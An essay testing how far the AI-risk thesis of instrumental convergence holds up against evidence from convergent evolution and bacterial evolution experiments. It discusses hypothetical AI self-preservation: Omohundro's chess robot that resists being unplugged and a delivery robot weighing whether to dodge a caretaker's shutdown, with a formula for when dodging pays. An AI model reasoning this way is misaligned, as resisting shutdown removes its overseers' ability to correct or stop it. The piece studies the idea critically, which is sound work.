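# How environment-dependent is instrumental convergence? Lessons from convergent evolution

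## The question and the two kinds of convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, above all surviving and acquiring resources. It comes from research on the risks of artificial intelligence, where it supports the worry that a machine built for a harmless purpose could still come into conflict with people. Whether a step helps an agent depends on what the agent can do and what follows from doing it, so the thesis is a claim about environments as well as goals, though most discussions focus on goals. Evolutionary biologists have long worked on the similar problem of why the same traits sometimes evolve repeatedly in distantly related organisms and sometimes only once.

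The thesis depends on the distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach a final goal. *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, illustrates this with plane tickets. Nearly everyone on a plane has bought a ticket to get somewhere, not for the sake of buying one. One passenger may be going to a funeral and another to a beach, but both had the instrumental goal of buying a ticket. If the airline let people board free, passengers would no longer share that goal, even though they still wanted to go to the same places.

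### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, written for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that such systems will try to improve themselves and make more rational decisions. They will also guard their utility functions (the numerical scores by which they rank outcomes), protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and try to use them efficiently.

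Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he gives the robot a utility function that rewards only winning games against good players. The robot can't play any more games if someone unplugs it, so it ranks that future very low and forms the subgoal of preventing it. Computing power helps it search for moves, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it also forms the subgoal of getting more of both.

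Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument for self-protection to a conditional: if a robot aims to play chess well, and it can't play once someone has switched it off, then it has reason to stop people from switching it off. The second condition is about the robot's situation rather than its goal, and in some situations it is false.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. Showing that a value is useful does not by itself show that agents will pursue it, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026)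 argues that the leading defences do not establish the thesis in a form strong enough to support the case for existential risk. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unaltered, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He observes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but filing one is a fairly convergent goal in contemporary societies because it avoids trouble that would interfere with many other goals. The example also shows how much convergence depends on the situation, since filing a return is pointless where there is no tax office.

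The phrase about situations gets less attention than the phrase about goals. Bostrom's own abstract mentions only sufficient intelligence and a wide range of final goals. Two later papers also leave situations out of their summaries of the thesis. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) introduces instrumental convergence as the idea that certain goals are useful for a very wide range of further goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is critical of the thesis, describes it as the idea that power, resources and self-preservation help with any goal.

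Bostrom is more careful in the body of the paper. He notes that software agents can copy themselves, so the survival of one body or program need not matter much to them. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for intelligence of its own. His biological example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to do it efficiently, or for a latecomer whose rivals have already taken what there was. But he also argues that even an agent built to make just 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit to keep checking its count, as long as doing so had no relevant downside. That condition also depends on the environment. Bostrom presents the cases where these goals are less useful as qualifications to a general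 rule. His wording leaves unclear whether they are rare exceptions or a large share of cases, because he doesn't say how wide "a wide range" is.

### Convergence in evolution

Natural selection acts on populations whose members differ in ways they can pass on. Variants that leave more offspring than others make up a growing share of the population over the generations. Fitness measures this success. A trait can raise fitness by improving survival, success in mating or the number of young, but whether it does depends on the environment. For example, a white coat hides an Arctic fox on snow but would make it easy to see in a dark forest.

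Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lines of descent. In *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, a review of what biologists can infer from such cases, Losos (2011) cites the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins. Sharks are fish and dolphins are mammals, and their distant ancestors looked nothing alike. Both swim fast, and it is hard to think of a process other than natural selection that would have given them the same shape.

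Biologists sometimes reserve the term parallel evolution for cases in which similar traits evolve separately from a similar starting point, often through the same genes or developmental processes. Many salamander species have gone from five toes to four in this way. The number of toes depends partly on how many cells the embryo's limb bud contains, so a toe can disappear as a by-product when a species evolves a smaller body or larger cells, even if nothing in the environment favours four toes. Biologists disagree about where to draw the line between parallel and convergent evolution, and Losos counts all independently evolved similarity as convergence.

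An outcome is contingent if it depends on chance events, or on earlier history that could easily have gone differently. *Contingency*, an essay from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, uses vascular plants, which have internal tissues for carrying water and nutrients, as its main example. Vascular plants appear to have evolved only once, about 420 to 430 million years ago, whereas trees have evolved from them many times. *Contingency* infers that trees were likely once vascular plants existed, but that vascular plants might never have evolved. A single origin is weak evidence for the second claim because it is only one case. Looking at the evolutionary record as a whole, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould stressed contingency, while his fellow palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris stressed convergence.

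The word "convergence" covers two different patterns. In biology, lineages with different starting points evolve similar traits under a single standard of success, leaving descendants. In Bostrom's thesis, agents with different final goals arrive at similar means of achieving them. The mechanisms also differ, since natural selection sorts existing variants without foresight, whereas Bostrom's agents work out in advance what will help them.

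### Goals, environment and history

Two agents may behave alike for at least three reasons. They may have the same final goal. They may be in the same environment, where the same steps are useful. Or they may share a history, meaning ancestry for organisms or training for AI systems. "Environment" here means the actions available to an agent and their consequences, and it includes the other agents around it. Losos uses the word similarly for organisms, counting habitat, climate and the other species present.

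The shark and the dolphin owe their shape largely to the environment, while the salamanders owe their missing toes largely to history. It is harder to tell which explains a shared behaviour. The LessWrong entry points out that natural selection gave people curiosity as a drive in its own right, whereas a pure planner would estimate what each piece of information was worth to its plans. A person and a planner might therefore seek the same information for different reasons. Similarly, if a hundred AI systems trained on the same human writing all avoided being switched off, that might reflect what people have written about death. It would support instrumental convergence only if the avoidance also served the systems' differing goals in the situations they were in.

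We can isolate the environment's effect by holding the other two factors fixed. Suppose a delivery robot's final goal is that as many of the day's 50 parcels as possible reach their addresses, no matter who carries them. Its hardware and software stay the same throughout, and a full battery lasts for 20 deliveries.

If the building has no charging point, the robot can deliver at most 20 parcels, and a useful subgoal is to save charge by taking short routes and delivering to nearby addresses first. If there is a charging point, and each trip to it uses as much charge as two deliveries, the robot can deliver 18 parcels, recharge, deliver 18 more, recharge again and deliver the last 14. Seeking energy is then a useful subgoal. On a day with only 15 parcels it isn't, because a trip to the charger just wastes time.

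Next, suppose that a caretaker means to switch the robot off at noon, with 30 parcels left. The robot could dodge the caretaker by a detour that costs it the time for five deliveries. If nobody else will carry the parcels, dodging gets 25 of them delivered and giving way gets none. But suppose an identical copy is waiting at the depot, and would deliver 28 of the 30 after a short handover. Giving way is now the better choice, by 28 to 25. In general, with *n* parcels left, *d* deliveries lost to the detour and *c* parcels that a replacement would deliver, dodging pays only if

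*n* − *d* > *c*.

Installing the copy changed only *c*, and that was enough to reverse the conclusion about self-protection. If the caretaker cuts the power to the whole building, no detour helps, so effort spent on dodging is wasted whatever the value of *c*.

Omohundro wrote that losing one copy of a system is less of a catastrophe when many are running, but that each copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. His reasoning holds for the robot. If there is an even chance that someone has tampered with the copy and that it will deliver nothing, the expected value of *c* falls from 28 to 14, and dodging is again the better choice. Bostrom thinks that for agents that can easily duplicate themselves, preserving the goal may matter more than preserving any one body. A robot with a copy at the depot would then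 have less reason to guard its own chassis and more reason to guard the copy's software. This is a change of subgoal, though a defender of the thesis could fairly describe both as the single subgoal of keeping something running that will deliver the parcels.

The amount of convergence therefore depends partly on how broadly one describes the subgoal. According to the LessWrong entry, "acquire resources" is a far safer candidate than "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes", because a narrow strategy has to beat many more alternatives, not just inaction. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco will get you there, but it is a poor choice when someone else sells one for $400. The breadth of the description also matters in biology. On a loose definition of "tree", according to *Contingency*, tree ferns and dragon trees count, and trees depend only on there being vascular plants. A stricter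 definition that requires growth rings makes them depend on the seed plants, a smaller and later group.

### What the comparison could settle

Omohundro (2009) made an early, brief comparison between AI and evolution in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation. He observed that rival species exploit one another's irrational behaviour, and that natural selection then tends to remove it. He added that this pressure acts only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all the weaknesses it could have. On that view, machines will converge more than evolved creatures do.

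Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that certain symmetries in an environment make it optimal, for most reward functions, to keep options open. They mention convergent evolution in only one sentence on related work, alongside an economic theory about paths of accumulation and the finding that computer vision networks reliably learn to detect edges.

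The fullest treatment is a forum post, *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023), which describes convergence as a basin. Only lineages that enter a certain region of possibilities are pulled towards the same form. Sharks and dolphins were in the basin because they hunted fish in open water and had backbones. Squid hunt in the same sea without backbones and look quite different. On this account, every case of convergence depends on earlier conditions. The post names instrumental convergence as one of several ideas in AI safety that assume a basin without establishing its boundaries, and suggests that some of these basins may not extend to advanced AI. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* applies the same reasoning to the concepts that AI systems learn, and holds that real, well-attested convergence can still break down when the architecture or the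 training changes.

None of this work examines the environment's role in detail. *Contingency* acknowledges that trees also need the right surroundings, but considers only ancestry. The biological record should be most useful on this question, because organisms live in an enormous variety of environments and biologists can check whether self-protection and resource gathering persist in all of them or disappear where they are no longer useful. If they persist nearly everywhere, that gives some independent support to Bostrom's "wide range of situations". If lineages regularly lose them, the thesis needs its conditions spelled out, and people who build AI systems might be able to weaken an unwanted subgoal by changing what an agent can do, as the copy at the depot did for the robot. The record is much less informative about the other half of Bostrom's wording, the wide range of final goals,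 because the standard of success under natural selection is the same for every lineage.

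## What repeated evolution can and cannot show

Biologists cannot rerun the history of life, but they argue about what would happen if they could. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to some point in the distant past and letting evolution run again. He expected a different living world each time, because so much had depended on chance events unlikely to recur. In *Replaying Evolution* (*American Scientist*, 2017), Blount contrasts this with the view of Conway Morris, who thinks that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited", and that natural selection would find the same solutions whatever accidents happened along the way.

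Conway Morris (2024) uses convergence as evidence. In *Life's Solution*, he points out that carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that combines carbon dioxide with water, has evolved independently at least five times, and he predicts that it will exist wherever there is carbon-based life. He goes much further in *Simon Conway Morris*, an interview for Why Are We Here?, where he estimates that a rerun of evolution would produce "something pretty similar to a human". That estimate has less support than the enzyme prediction because humans are known to have evolved only once.

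### Two senses of contingency

*Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty, 2006) distinguishes two claims in Gould's writing. One is that the same start can lead to different outcomes. Gould's main example was the Cambrian period, when a great variety of animals appeared but only a few kinds survived an apparent mass extinction. *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of the vertebrates, survived, while the equally successful *Opabinia* died out. Gould suspected that survival was closer to a lottery than to a contest the better-adapted animals would win every time. If so, evolution starting again from the same point might have left descendants of *Opabinia* and perhaps no humans.

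The other claim is that where evolution ends up depends on where it started. Gould held that evolution is unlike a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have started anywhere inside the rim, so you can't infer where it began from where it ended up. Whales and fish both lack legs, and it is clear enough why swimmers do without them. But whales still have a rudimentary pelvis, a trace of their four-legged ancestors that natural selection has not completely erased.

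The two claims involve different causes. Chance mutations, and the order in which they happen to arise, can make identical populations evolve differently. Inherited limits on variation have the opposite effect, because a lineage's past restricts how it can change. In a later blog post, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, Beatty objects that the common reading of Gould's experiment, in which small initial differences grow into large ones, captures only part of what Gould meant.

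Dependence on the starting point matters more for instrumental convergence. The starting point is an agent's final goal, and the question is how wide a range of final goals leads to the same instrumental goals in a given environment.

### When a repeat counts as a replication

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, examine what the many known cases of convergence prove against Gould. They take his thesis to be that important outcomes in evolution are "radically contingent", meaning they depend on events that would not recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. The thesis is about how often outcomes would occur, not whether anyone could have predicted them. Even if an observer in the age of the dinosaurs had foreseen the asteroid, the rise of the mammals would still have depended on it.

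Gould's opponents need three premises, which the eye illustrates. First, the same design problem must come up throughout the history of life, as the problem of using light does. Second, the problem must have few good solutions, just as the laws of optics allow only a few designs for forming an image. Third, natural selection must be able to reach those solutions from very different starting bodies, despite the limits that each lineage inherits.

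A repeated trait supports these premises only if the lineages evolved it independently. By the usual definition, they did if their common ancestor lacked the trait. But they may still have inherited the same genes and developmental processes, which made the trait easy to build. Powell and Mariscal call the result a "Gouldian repetition" if this shared inheritance could easily have been different, and they reserve "true convergence" for other cases. Gould cited crustaceans, whose front walking legs have repeatedly evolved into feeding appendages through the same inherited pathways.

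Such repetitions support none of the three premises. The design problem may arise only for animals with that body plan, and the shortage of solutions may come from the shared machinery rather than physics. These cases also cannot show natural selection overcoming inherited limits, because the inheritance helped produce the repetition. The matching sets of *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands are a well-known field case. Powell and Mariscal reject them as a test of Gould's thesis because the lizards all began with very similar developmental equipment.

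Repeated evolution is stronger evidence when the cases are independent. Suppose that 12 lineages face the same problem and all evolve the same trait. If each had an independent chance *p* of doing so, the probability of 12 successes is *p*¹². This is below 5% whenever *p* is less than about 0.78, so we can be 95% confident that *p* is above 0.78. Now suppose that the 12 lineages descend from only three ancestors, each of which passed on machinery that largely determined the outcome. There are then only three independent trials, and the lower bound on *p* falls to about 0.37, where *p*³ is 5%. The same 12 successes are now compatible with a trait that evolves less than half the time. With a single ancestor, the bound falls to 0.05.

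Most real cases will lie between full independence and none. How much to discount the evidence also depends on the question being asked. The 12 cases are still good evidence that the trait will evolve again in lineages that already have the machinery. Powell and Mariscal accept this, and expect Gouldian repetitions to recur if evolution is replayed from a point only a short way back. The same caution applies to AI models that share much of their training.

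The number of times a trait has evolved can therefore be misleading. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, and flowers specialised for pollination by beetles have evolved more than 20 times, but these traits could evolve only because ants and beetles existed. Vessels for carrying water have evolved far less often, yet they are better evidence against Gould because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere. Powell and Mariscal hold that a convergent pattern extends only as far as the rarest condition it depends on, whether in the environment or in the organism.

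Image-forming eyes are among Powell and Mariscal's strongest cases. Camera-type eyes, which focus light through a lens, have evolved in vertebrates, arthropods, molluscs, cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish) and even some single-celled organisms. Gould objected that the same gene, *Pax-6*, triggers eye development in animals as different as insects and mammals, so the eyes might be Gouldian repetitions, which depend on shared inheritance. Powell and Mariscal reply that *Pax-6* does not produce the specific features that make the eyes similar, and that the common ancestor probably had the gene but not complex eyes. They leave open whether the ability to detect light at all would evolve again.

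Losos replies more generally that finding the same gene behind a repeated trait does not prove that the lineages had no alternative, because the trait may be the best one for that environment. To tell the difference, biologists can look for other variants in the population, or produce them by selective breeding or genetic manipulation and measure how well they do. He also warns that similarity can arise without the environment causing it, since simulated lineages that changed purely at random often came to resemble each other.

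Where nobody has studied the genes, evolutionary distance is a rough guide to whether repeats are independent. The review *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites evidence that more distantly related lineages reuse the same genes less often. Similar environments also seem to produce less convergence between distant relatives, according to *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, because the lineages start from such different places. This second finding favours Gould, and it means that the most informative repeats, those between distant lineages, are the rarest.

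### How finely to describe a trait

Gould accepted that physical laws shape the general form of organisms. But he thought the channels set by these laws are "so broad relative to the details that fascinate us" that contingency decides nearly everything of interest. Powell and Mariscal object that he never explained why the details should be more interesting than the channels.

Much of the dispute depends on how finely people describe a trait. The palaeontologist George McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa would be streamlined and look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Powell and Mariscal think Gould would have agreed if McGhee meant only that they would be spindle-shaped. The evidence for a fuller resemblance to porpoises is thin, because that has evolved only among vertebrates. Squid are spindle-shaped too, but they have little else in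 common with porpoises apart from their eyes.

Losos met the same difficulty in *Why Hasn't Evolution Made Another Platypus?* (2017), an essay in *Nautilus*. Birds, bats and the extinct pterosaurs all evolved wings from their forelimbs, but birds fly with feathers and the other two with stretched skin. Baleen whales and whale sharks both strain small prey from huge mouthfuls of water, but their filters are built quite differently. Losos counts the wings as convergent and the filters as non-convergent, and he admits that there is no right answer in such cases. His earlier review suggests a partial remedy, which is to compare what the structures enable the animals to do. For example, bird and bat wings both permit flight, however differently they evolved.

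Describing traits by their function makes convergence easier to find, but it can also make it trivial. "Organisms will evolve ways of keeping a viable temperature" is almost certainly true, because almost anything from fur to basking in the sun would satisfy it. Predicting insulation is riskier, and predicting blubber is riskier still. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) similarly finds that evolution can be unpredictable at the level of individual mutations and more predictable at higher levels. The camera eye is valuable evidence because its design is both detailed and widespread.

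Self-preservation and resource acquisition are broad descriptions, like temperature control. Gould could have accepted that nearly all organisms do something to stay alive and take in energy. But the concern about AI is that machines will do narrower things, such as resisting shutdown or taking resources that people need. Convergence on the broad descriptions does not show that machines will converge on these specific behaviors.

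### The lineages that did something else

Lists of convergent traits usually record only the successes. To estimate how often an environment produces a trait, one also has to count the lineages that faced the same problem and did not evolve it. If the earlier example had included another 24 lineages that faced the problem without evolving the trait, the success rate would be 12 out of 36, or a third, however independent the trials were.

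These failures can be numerous. Powell and Mariscal note that about 70 lineages with eyespots (simple light-sensitive patches) have never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They reply that Gould's thesis implies an outcome like the camera eye would not reappear in thousands of replays of evolution, so several independent origins in a single history count heavily against it, however many lineages never evolved one. They add that it is hard to say which lineages really faced the same problem, since some may have needed only an eyespot. The first reply is a good one against Gould, but it doesn't help Bostrom, whose thesis requires a high rate of convergence.

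The platypus is a more striking case because nothing like it has evolved anywhere else. It feeds on crayfish and other invertebrates at the bottom of Australian streams, finding them with electrical sensors in its bill. Losos observes that North America has plenty of streams full of crayfish, many in similar climates, but no equivalent of the platypus. By contrast, perhaps no other mammal ever faced the same conditions as the koala. Its slow digestion and long hours of sleep suit a diet of poisonous eucalyptus leaves, and eucalyptus grew naturally only in Australia.

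Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, counts such one-offs as evidence for contingency and lists four possible explanations, which can overlap:

- The environment was unique.
- Natural selection was too weak or inconsistent to produce the same result each time.
- The problem had several equally good solutions.
- An improbable event, such as a chance migration, sent the lineage in another direction.

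Wong argues that each of these undermines at least one of two assumptions behind the belief in repeatable evolution: that the same environment reliably produces the same trait, and that the relevant environments recur. The platypus seems to count against the first and the koala against the second. This distinction is useful for instrumental convergence because a subgoal might be useful to every agent in a given situation even though few agents are ever in that situation. A thesis about "a wide range of situations" would then fail because the situations that make the subgoal useful are too rare.

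Wong also argues that a claim about repeatability is incomplete unless it specifies the range of circumstances it covers. For example, someone can consistently hold that early animal evolution was highly contingent and later evolution was not. Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of situations" is incomplete in the same way, because it doesn't specify which situations it covers.

Conway Morris's side replies that there is usually one best solution, which is why the same traits keep appearing. Losos doubts that this holds generally. Animals that live among lions have evolved speed, camouflage, armour, horns and venom, and more than one of these may work equally well. A better solution may also be out of reach. A muscular tail might make a diving bird a faster swimmer, but birds lost their long bony tails over 100 million years ago, and an early, short version of a new one could slow the bird down.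 Natural selection will not take a lineage through a worse stage to reach a better one. An agent that plans ahead could accept a temporary disadvantage, so this obstacle to convergence should be weaker for planners.

The defences against lions also show that the number of failures depends on how the trait is described. The impala and the tortoise count as failures if the trait is horns like the buffalo's, but not if it is any defence against lions, since all three animals protect themselves.

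Some lineages may have failed to evolve a trait only because others evolved it first. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* argues this for the capture of energy from light, which evolved twice early in the history of life, by two very different chemical routes. On this account, once organisms using those two systems had filled the available niches, newcomers with a third system could not compete, however easily it might have evolved in an empty world. If so, the later lineages were not independent trials of the original problem because, like Bostrom's latecomer, they faced an environment that the first arrivals had changed.

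The physical environment can also reduce the number of lineages that had a real chance to evolve a trait. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question the idea that human evolution required several extremely improbable steps, such as the origin of complex cells. They propose that conditions on Earth may have made some of these steps impossible for most of the planet's history. If so, a step would have happened late and only once because suitable conditions appeared recently, and lineages that lived before then would not count as failed attempts.

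### Repeats that left no trace

An innovation can also look unique because the other lineages that evolved it have died out, as the palaeobiologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006. According to *Life, the Remake*, from UC Davis, he reviewed 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique, including feathers, sex, human language and the genetic code, and compared them with another 55. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports that apparently unique innovations became more common the further back he looked. Vermeij's explanation was that the older an innovation is, the more time the other lineages that evolved it have had to die out, and the less likely anyone is to find their fossils.

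His counts of 23 and 55 do not give a rate, because they depend on which innovations he listed and how finely he described them. His explanation for the pattern is plausible, but it is also plausible that early evolution really was less repeatable. Lineages that faced a problem, did not evolve the trait and died out are missing from the fading record, as are some that succeeded, so filling the gaps might lower the estimated success rate.

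Mills and colleagues describe a test that the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986 for whether a trait evolved more than once but was later lost. A trait that depends on many genes should leave some trace in a lineage's descendants even after they lose it. If such a trait appears only once and no other living group shows traces of it, Barrow and Tipler would conclude that it was unlikely to evolve. The test can detect a trait that a surviving lineage has lost, but it is much less useful when the whole lineage is extinct, which is the situation Vermeij had in mind.

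Vermeij and Tracy Thomson have since studied when new traits arose in molluscs, whose hard shells fossilise well. They identified 96 distinct traits, many of which later evolved again in modified form. UC Davis reports in *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* that 46 of them first appeared in the group's first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years. The other 50 appeared over the next 444 million years, about one every 9 million. Missing fossils do not easily explain this early cluster, because a gap in the record makes a trait seem to have first appeared later than it did.

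Vermeij concludes that mollusc evolution has become more predictable. Gould's supporters could accept the figures but argue that if later molluscs were mostly modifying traits their ancestors had already evolved, many of the repeats would be Gouldian repetitions, and the growing predictability would be due as much to shared history as to the environment.

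## When evolution repeats itself and when it does not

In an evolution experiment, researchers know how many populations faced a problem, so they can count the failures as well as the successes. They can also choose where each population starts. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) surveyed 51 such studies of 17 species, ranging from viruses to multicellular organisms. Thirty-five studies put identical populations in identical conditions to see whether they would diverge, 14 put populations with different histories in the same conditions, and 5 restarted evolution from stored ancestors (a few studies used more than one design). Populations in the same experiment usually changed in the same general direction. They differed more in individual traits than in overall fitness, and often differed most in their genes. Blount and his colleagues picked the studies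 for their variety, so the survey can't be used to estimate an overall rate of repetition.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-known of these experiments began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each lives in its own flask of weak glucose solution. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh solution, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings. The bacteria cannot exchange genes, and nothing passes between flasks, so differences between populations can come only from mutation, natural selection and the chance loss of variants. Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen cells stay alive, so they can be compared directly with their descendants. The populations have now passed 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution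 of Escherichia coli*.

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that fitness rose in all 12 populations, quickly at first and then more slowly. All 12 came to grow faster on glucose, began growing sooner after each transfer, and evolved larger cells. They also all lost the ability to feed on another sugar, ribose, through similar DNA deletions. At least three genes mutated in every population, although most genes did not mutate in any. When the same gene changed in several populations, the exact mutation usually differed.

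The populations also diverged. Half of them evolved much higher mutation rates. One split into two types. The first grows faster on glucose, and the second survives better after the glucose runs out, partly by feeding on dead cells of the first. Fitness on glucose stayed similar across the 12 populations, though small differences persisted. The variation between populations after 2,000 generations was about a hundred times as large on maltose and lactose, two sugars absent from the flasks. Populations that performed almost equally well in the environment where they had evolved could perform very differently in another.

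All 12 populations began as the same clone, so these similarities are parallel evolution under the most favourable conditions possible. They show that natural selection can overcome a good deal of chance, but not that it would bring very different organisms to the same result.

### A food source that eleven populations never used

The solution in the flasks also contains citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of the glucose. The microbiologist Bernard Davis added it to the recipe in the 1940s for unrelated experiments with penicillin. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell, but normally cannot take it in when oxygen is present. Microbiologists treat this inability as one of the defining features of the species. A cell that could take in citrate despite the oxygen would have a large supply of food with no competitors.

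No population grew on citrate for about 31,000 generations. In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one flask was unusually cloudy. Cloudiness had always come from contamination, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. Tests confirmed that the bacteria descended from the original clone and were growing on citrate. In the frozen samples, the first citrate users appeared at generation 31,500, when they made up about 0.5% of the population. A search of the other 11 populations found no citrate users.

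There were two plausible explanations. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. Or it might need a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already carried certain others, and so depend on the population's history. Letting the population evolve again from earlier points could help distinguish the two. If a single rare mutation was responsible, citrate use should be equally unlikely from every starting point. If history mattered, it should be more likely from starting points after some generation.

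In 2008, Blount, Borland and Lenski published three experiments that tested this with frozen samples from the population.

| Replay | Attempts | New citrate users | Source of the successful clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers, as in the original experiment, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | Generations 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Cells left for 59 days on plates with citrate as the only food | 340 | 5 | Generations 32,000 and 32,500 |
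| A larger version of the plate experiment, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | Generations 20,000 to 32,000 |

All 17 new citrate users came from clones of generation 20,000 or later. The 852 attempts with earlier clones produced none. If those clones had succeeded as often as the later ones in each experiment, we would expect four or five. The researchers tested whether the successful clones came from later generations than chance would explain, and obtained *p*-values of 0.009, 0.0007 and 0.08. The largest experiment gave the weakest result, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced two mutants. The combined *p*-value was below 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the chance of evolving citrate use depended on the population's history.

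But history did not make citrate use likely. Even among the later clones, only 17 of 2,360 attempts succeeded. Blount and his colleagues estimated that in clones with the necessary background, the mutation occurs about 6.6 times in 10 trillion cell divisions. A typical change to a single letter of *E. coli* DNA is roughly 750 times as common. Genome sequencing later traced the ability to an unusual mutation, which copied a stretch of DNA and put the gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present.

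*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to appear. According to Blount and colleagues' summary of the findings, citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the original ancestor. But early in the experiment, other mutations improved growth on glucose by far more, and cells carrying them would have outcompeted any rare citrate user. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly beneficial again, and by then no mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were spreading through the population. Weak citrate users could therefore survive long enough to evolve into good ones.

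This result is surprising for a thesis about acquiring resources, because 11 of the 12 populations never used a plentiful food, even though the environment was the same in every flask. The main obstacle was that the first step toward using it brought little or no immediate benefit. An agent that plans ahead could get past that obstacle, so the result is better evidence about the limits of natural selection than about the limits of instrumental convergence.

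An outcome can depend on history and still be repeatable. Suppose that mutation B is useful only after mutation A, and that A is so beneficial that every population acquires it. Then B evolves every time, even though it depends on A. Something like this may be common in starving bacteria, since *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* also reports frequent historical contingency, meaning that the benefit of a mutation often depends heavily on earlier ones. Citrate use was hard to repeat because not every population acquired the earlier mutations, and because the final step was rare even in those that did.

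### Separating adaptation, chance and history

Travisano and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*, devised a way to measure all three influences in one experiment. They took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations and used each clone to start three new populations. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose instead of glucose. The clones had adapted to glucose separately, and some initially grew much better on maltose than others.

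For any trait, we can write the final value in population *j* founded by clone *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *h*ᵢ + *c*ᵢⱼ.

Here *m* is the average over all 36 populations, *h*ᵢ is how much the average of the three populations from clone *i* differs from *m*, and *c*ᵢⱼ is how much one population differs from its own group's average. A change in *m* over the experiment reflects adaptation to maltose. Variation in *c* must be due to chance, because the populations in a group had the same ancestor and environment. Variation in *h* beyond what chance would produce is the lasting effect of history.

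For example, suppose one clone starts with a fitness of 0.7 and another with 1.1. If the populations from both clones end up between 1.15 and 1.25, adaptation has erased the effect of history. If those from the first clone all end up near 0.9 and those from the second near 1.3, every population has improved but the effect of history remains.

Fitness on maltose resembled the first case, as the populations rapidly converged whatever their ancestors' fitness had been. Cell size, which was only weakly related to fitness, depended much more on history and chance. The environment therefore largely determined the trait under strong selection and had less influence on the other.

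The convergence in fitness is limited evidence for instrumental convergence, which is a claim about means. Fitness is the standard of success, so if 36 populations reach the same fitness, they have all become equally good at living on maltose, possibly by different means. According to LTEE, the website of Lenski's experiment, similar fitness is perhaps unsurprising because fitness combines the effects of all the underlying changes. The traits and genes behind the fitness are a better comparison, and the effects of history often persist in them.

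The clones in this experiment had also evolved separately for only 2,000 generations. Later experiments with more varied starting points gave mixed results. Blount and colleagues describe a study of 230 yeast strains, bred from two very different parents, in which later adaptation strongly tended to erase earlier differences. But *E. coli* strains from different host animals adapted to glucose at different rates, and their initial fitness did not explain the variation. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* found that ancient and recent history both affected fitness, but only recent history did so predictably. Blount and colleagues conclude that natural selection is less able to make populations converge the longer they have evolved separately and the more their past environments differed.

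### A virus that depended on its host's evolution

Researchers controlled the environment in Lenski's flasks, but other organisms can make an environment much less predictable. Meyer and colleagues (2012) studied lambda, a virus that infects *E. coli*, in *Repeatability and Contingency in the Evolution of a Key Innovation in Phage Lambda*. Lambda normally attaches to a protein called LamB on the cell's surface. When they grew the virus and bacteria together in 96 flasks, the virus evolved the ability to enter through a different protein, OmpF, in 24 of them.

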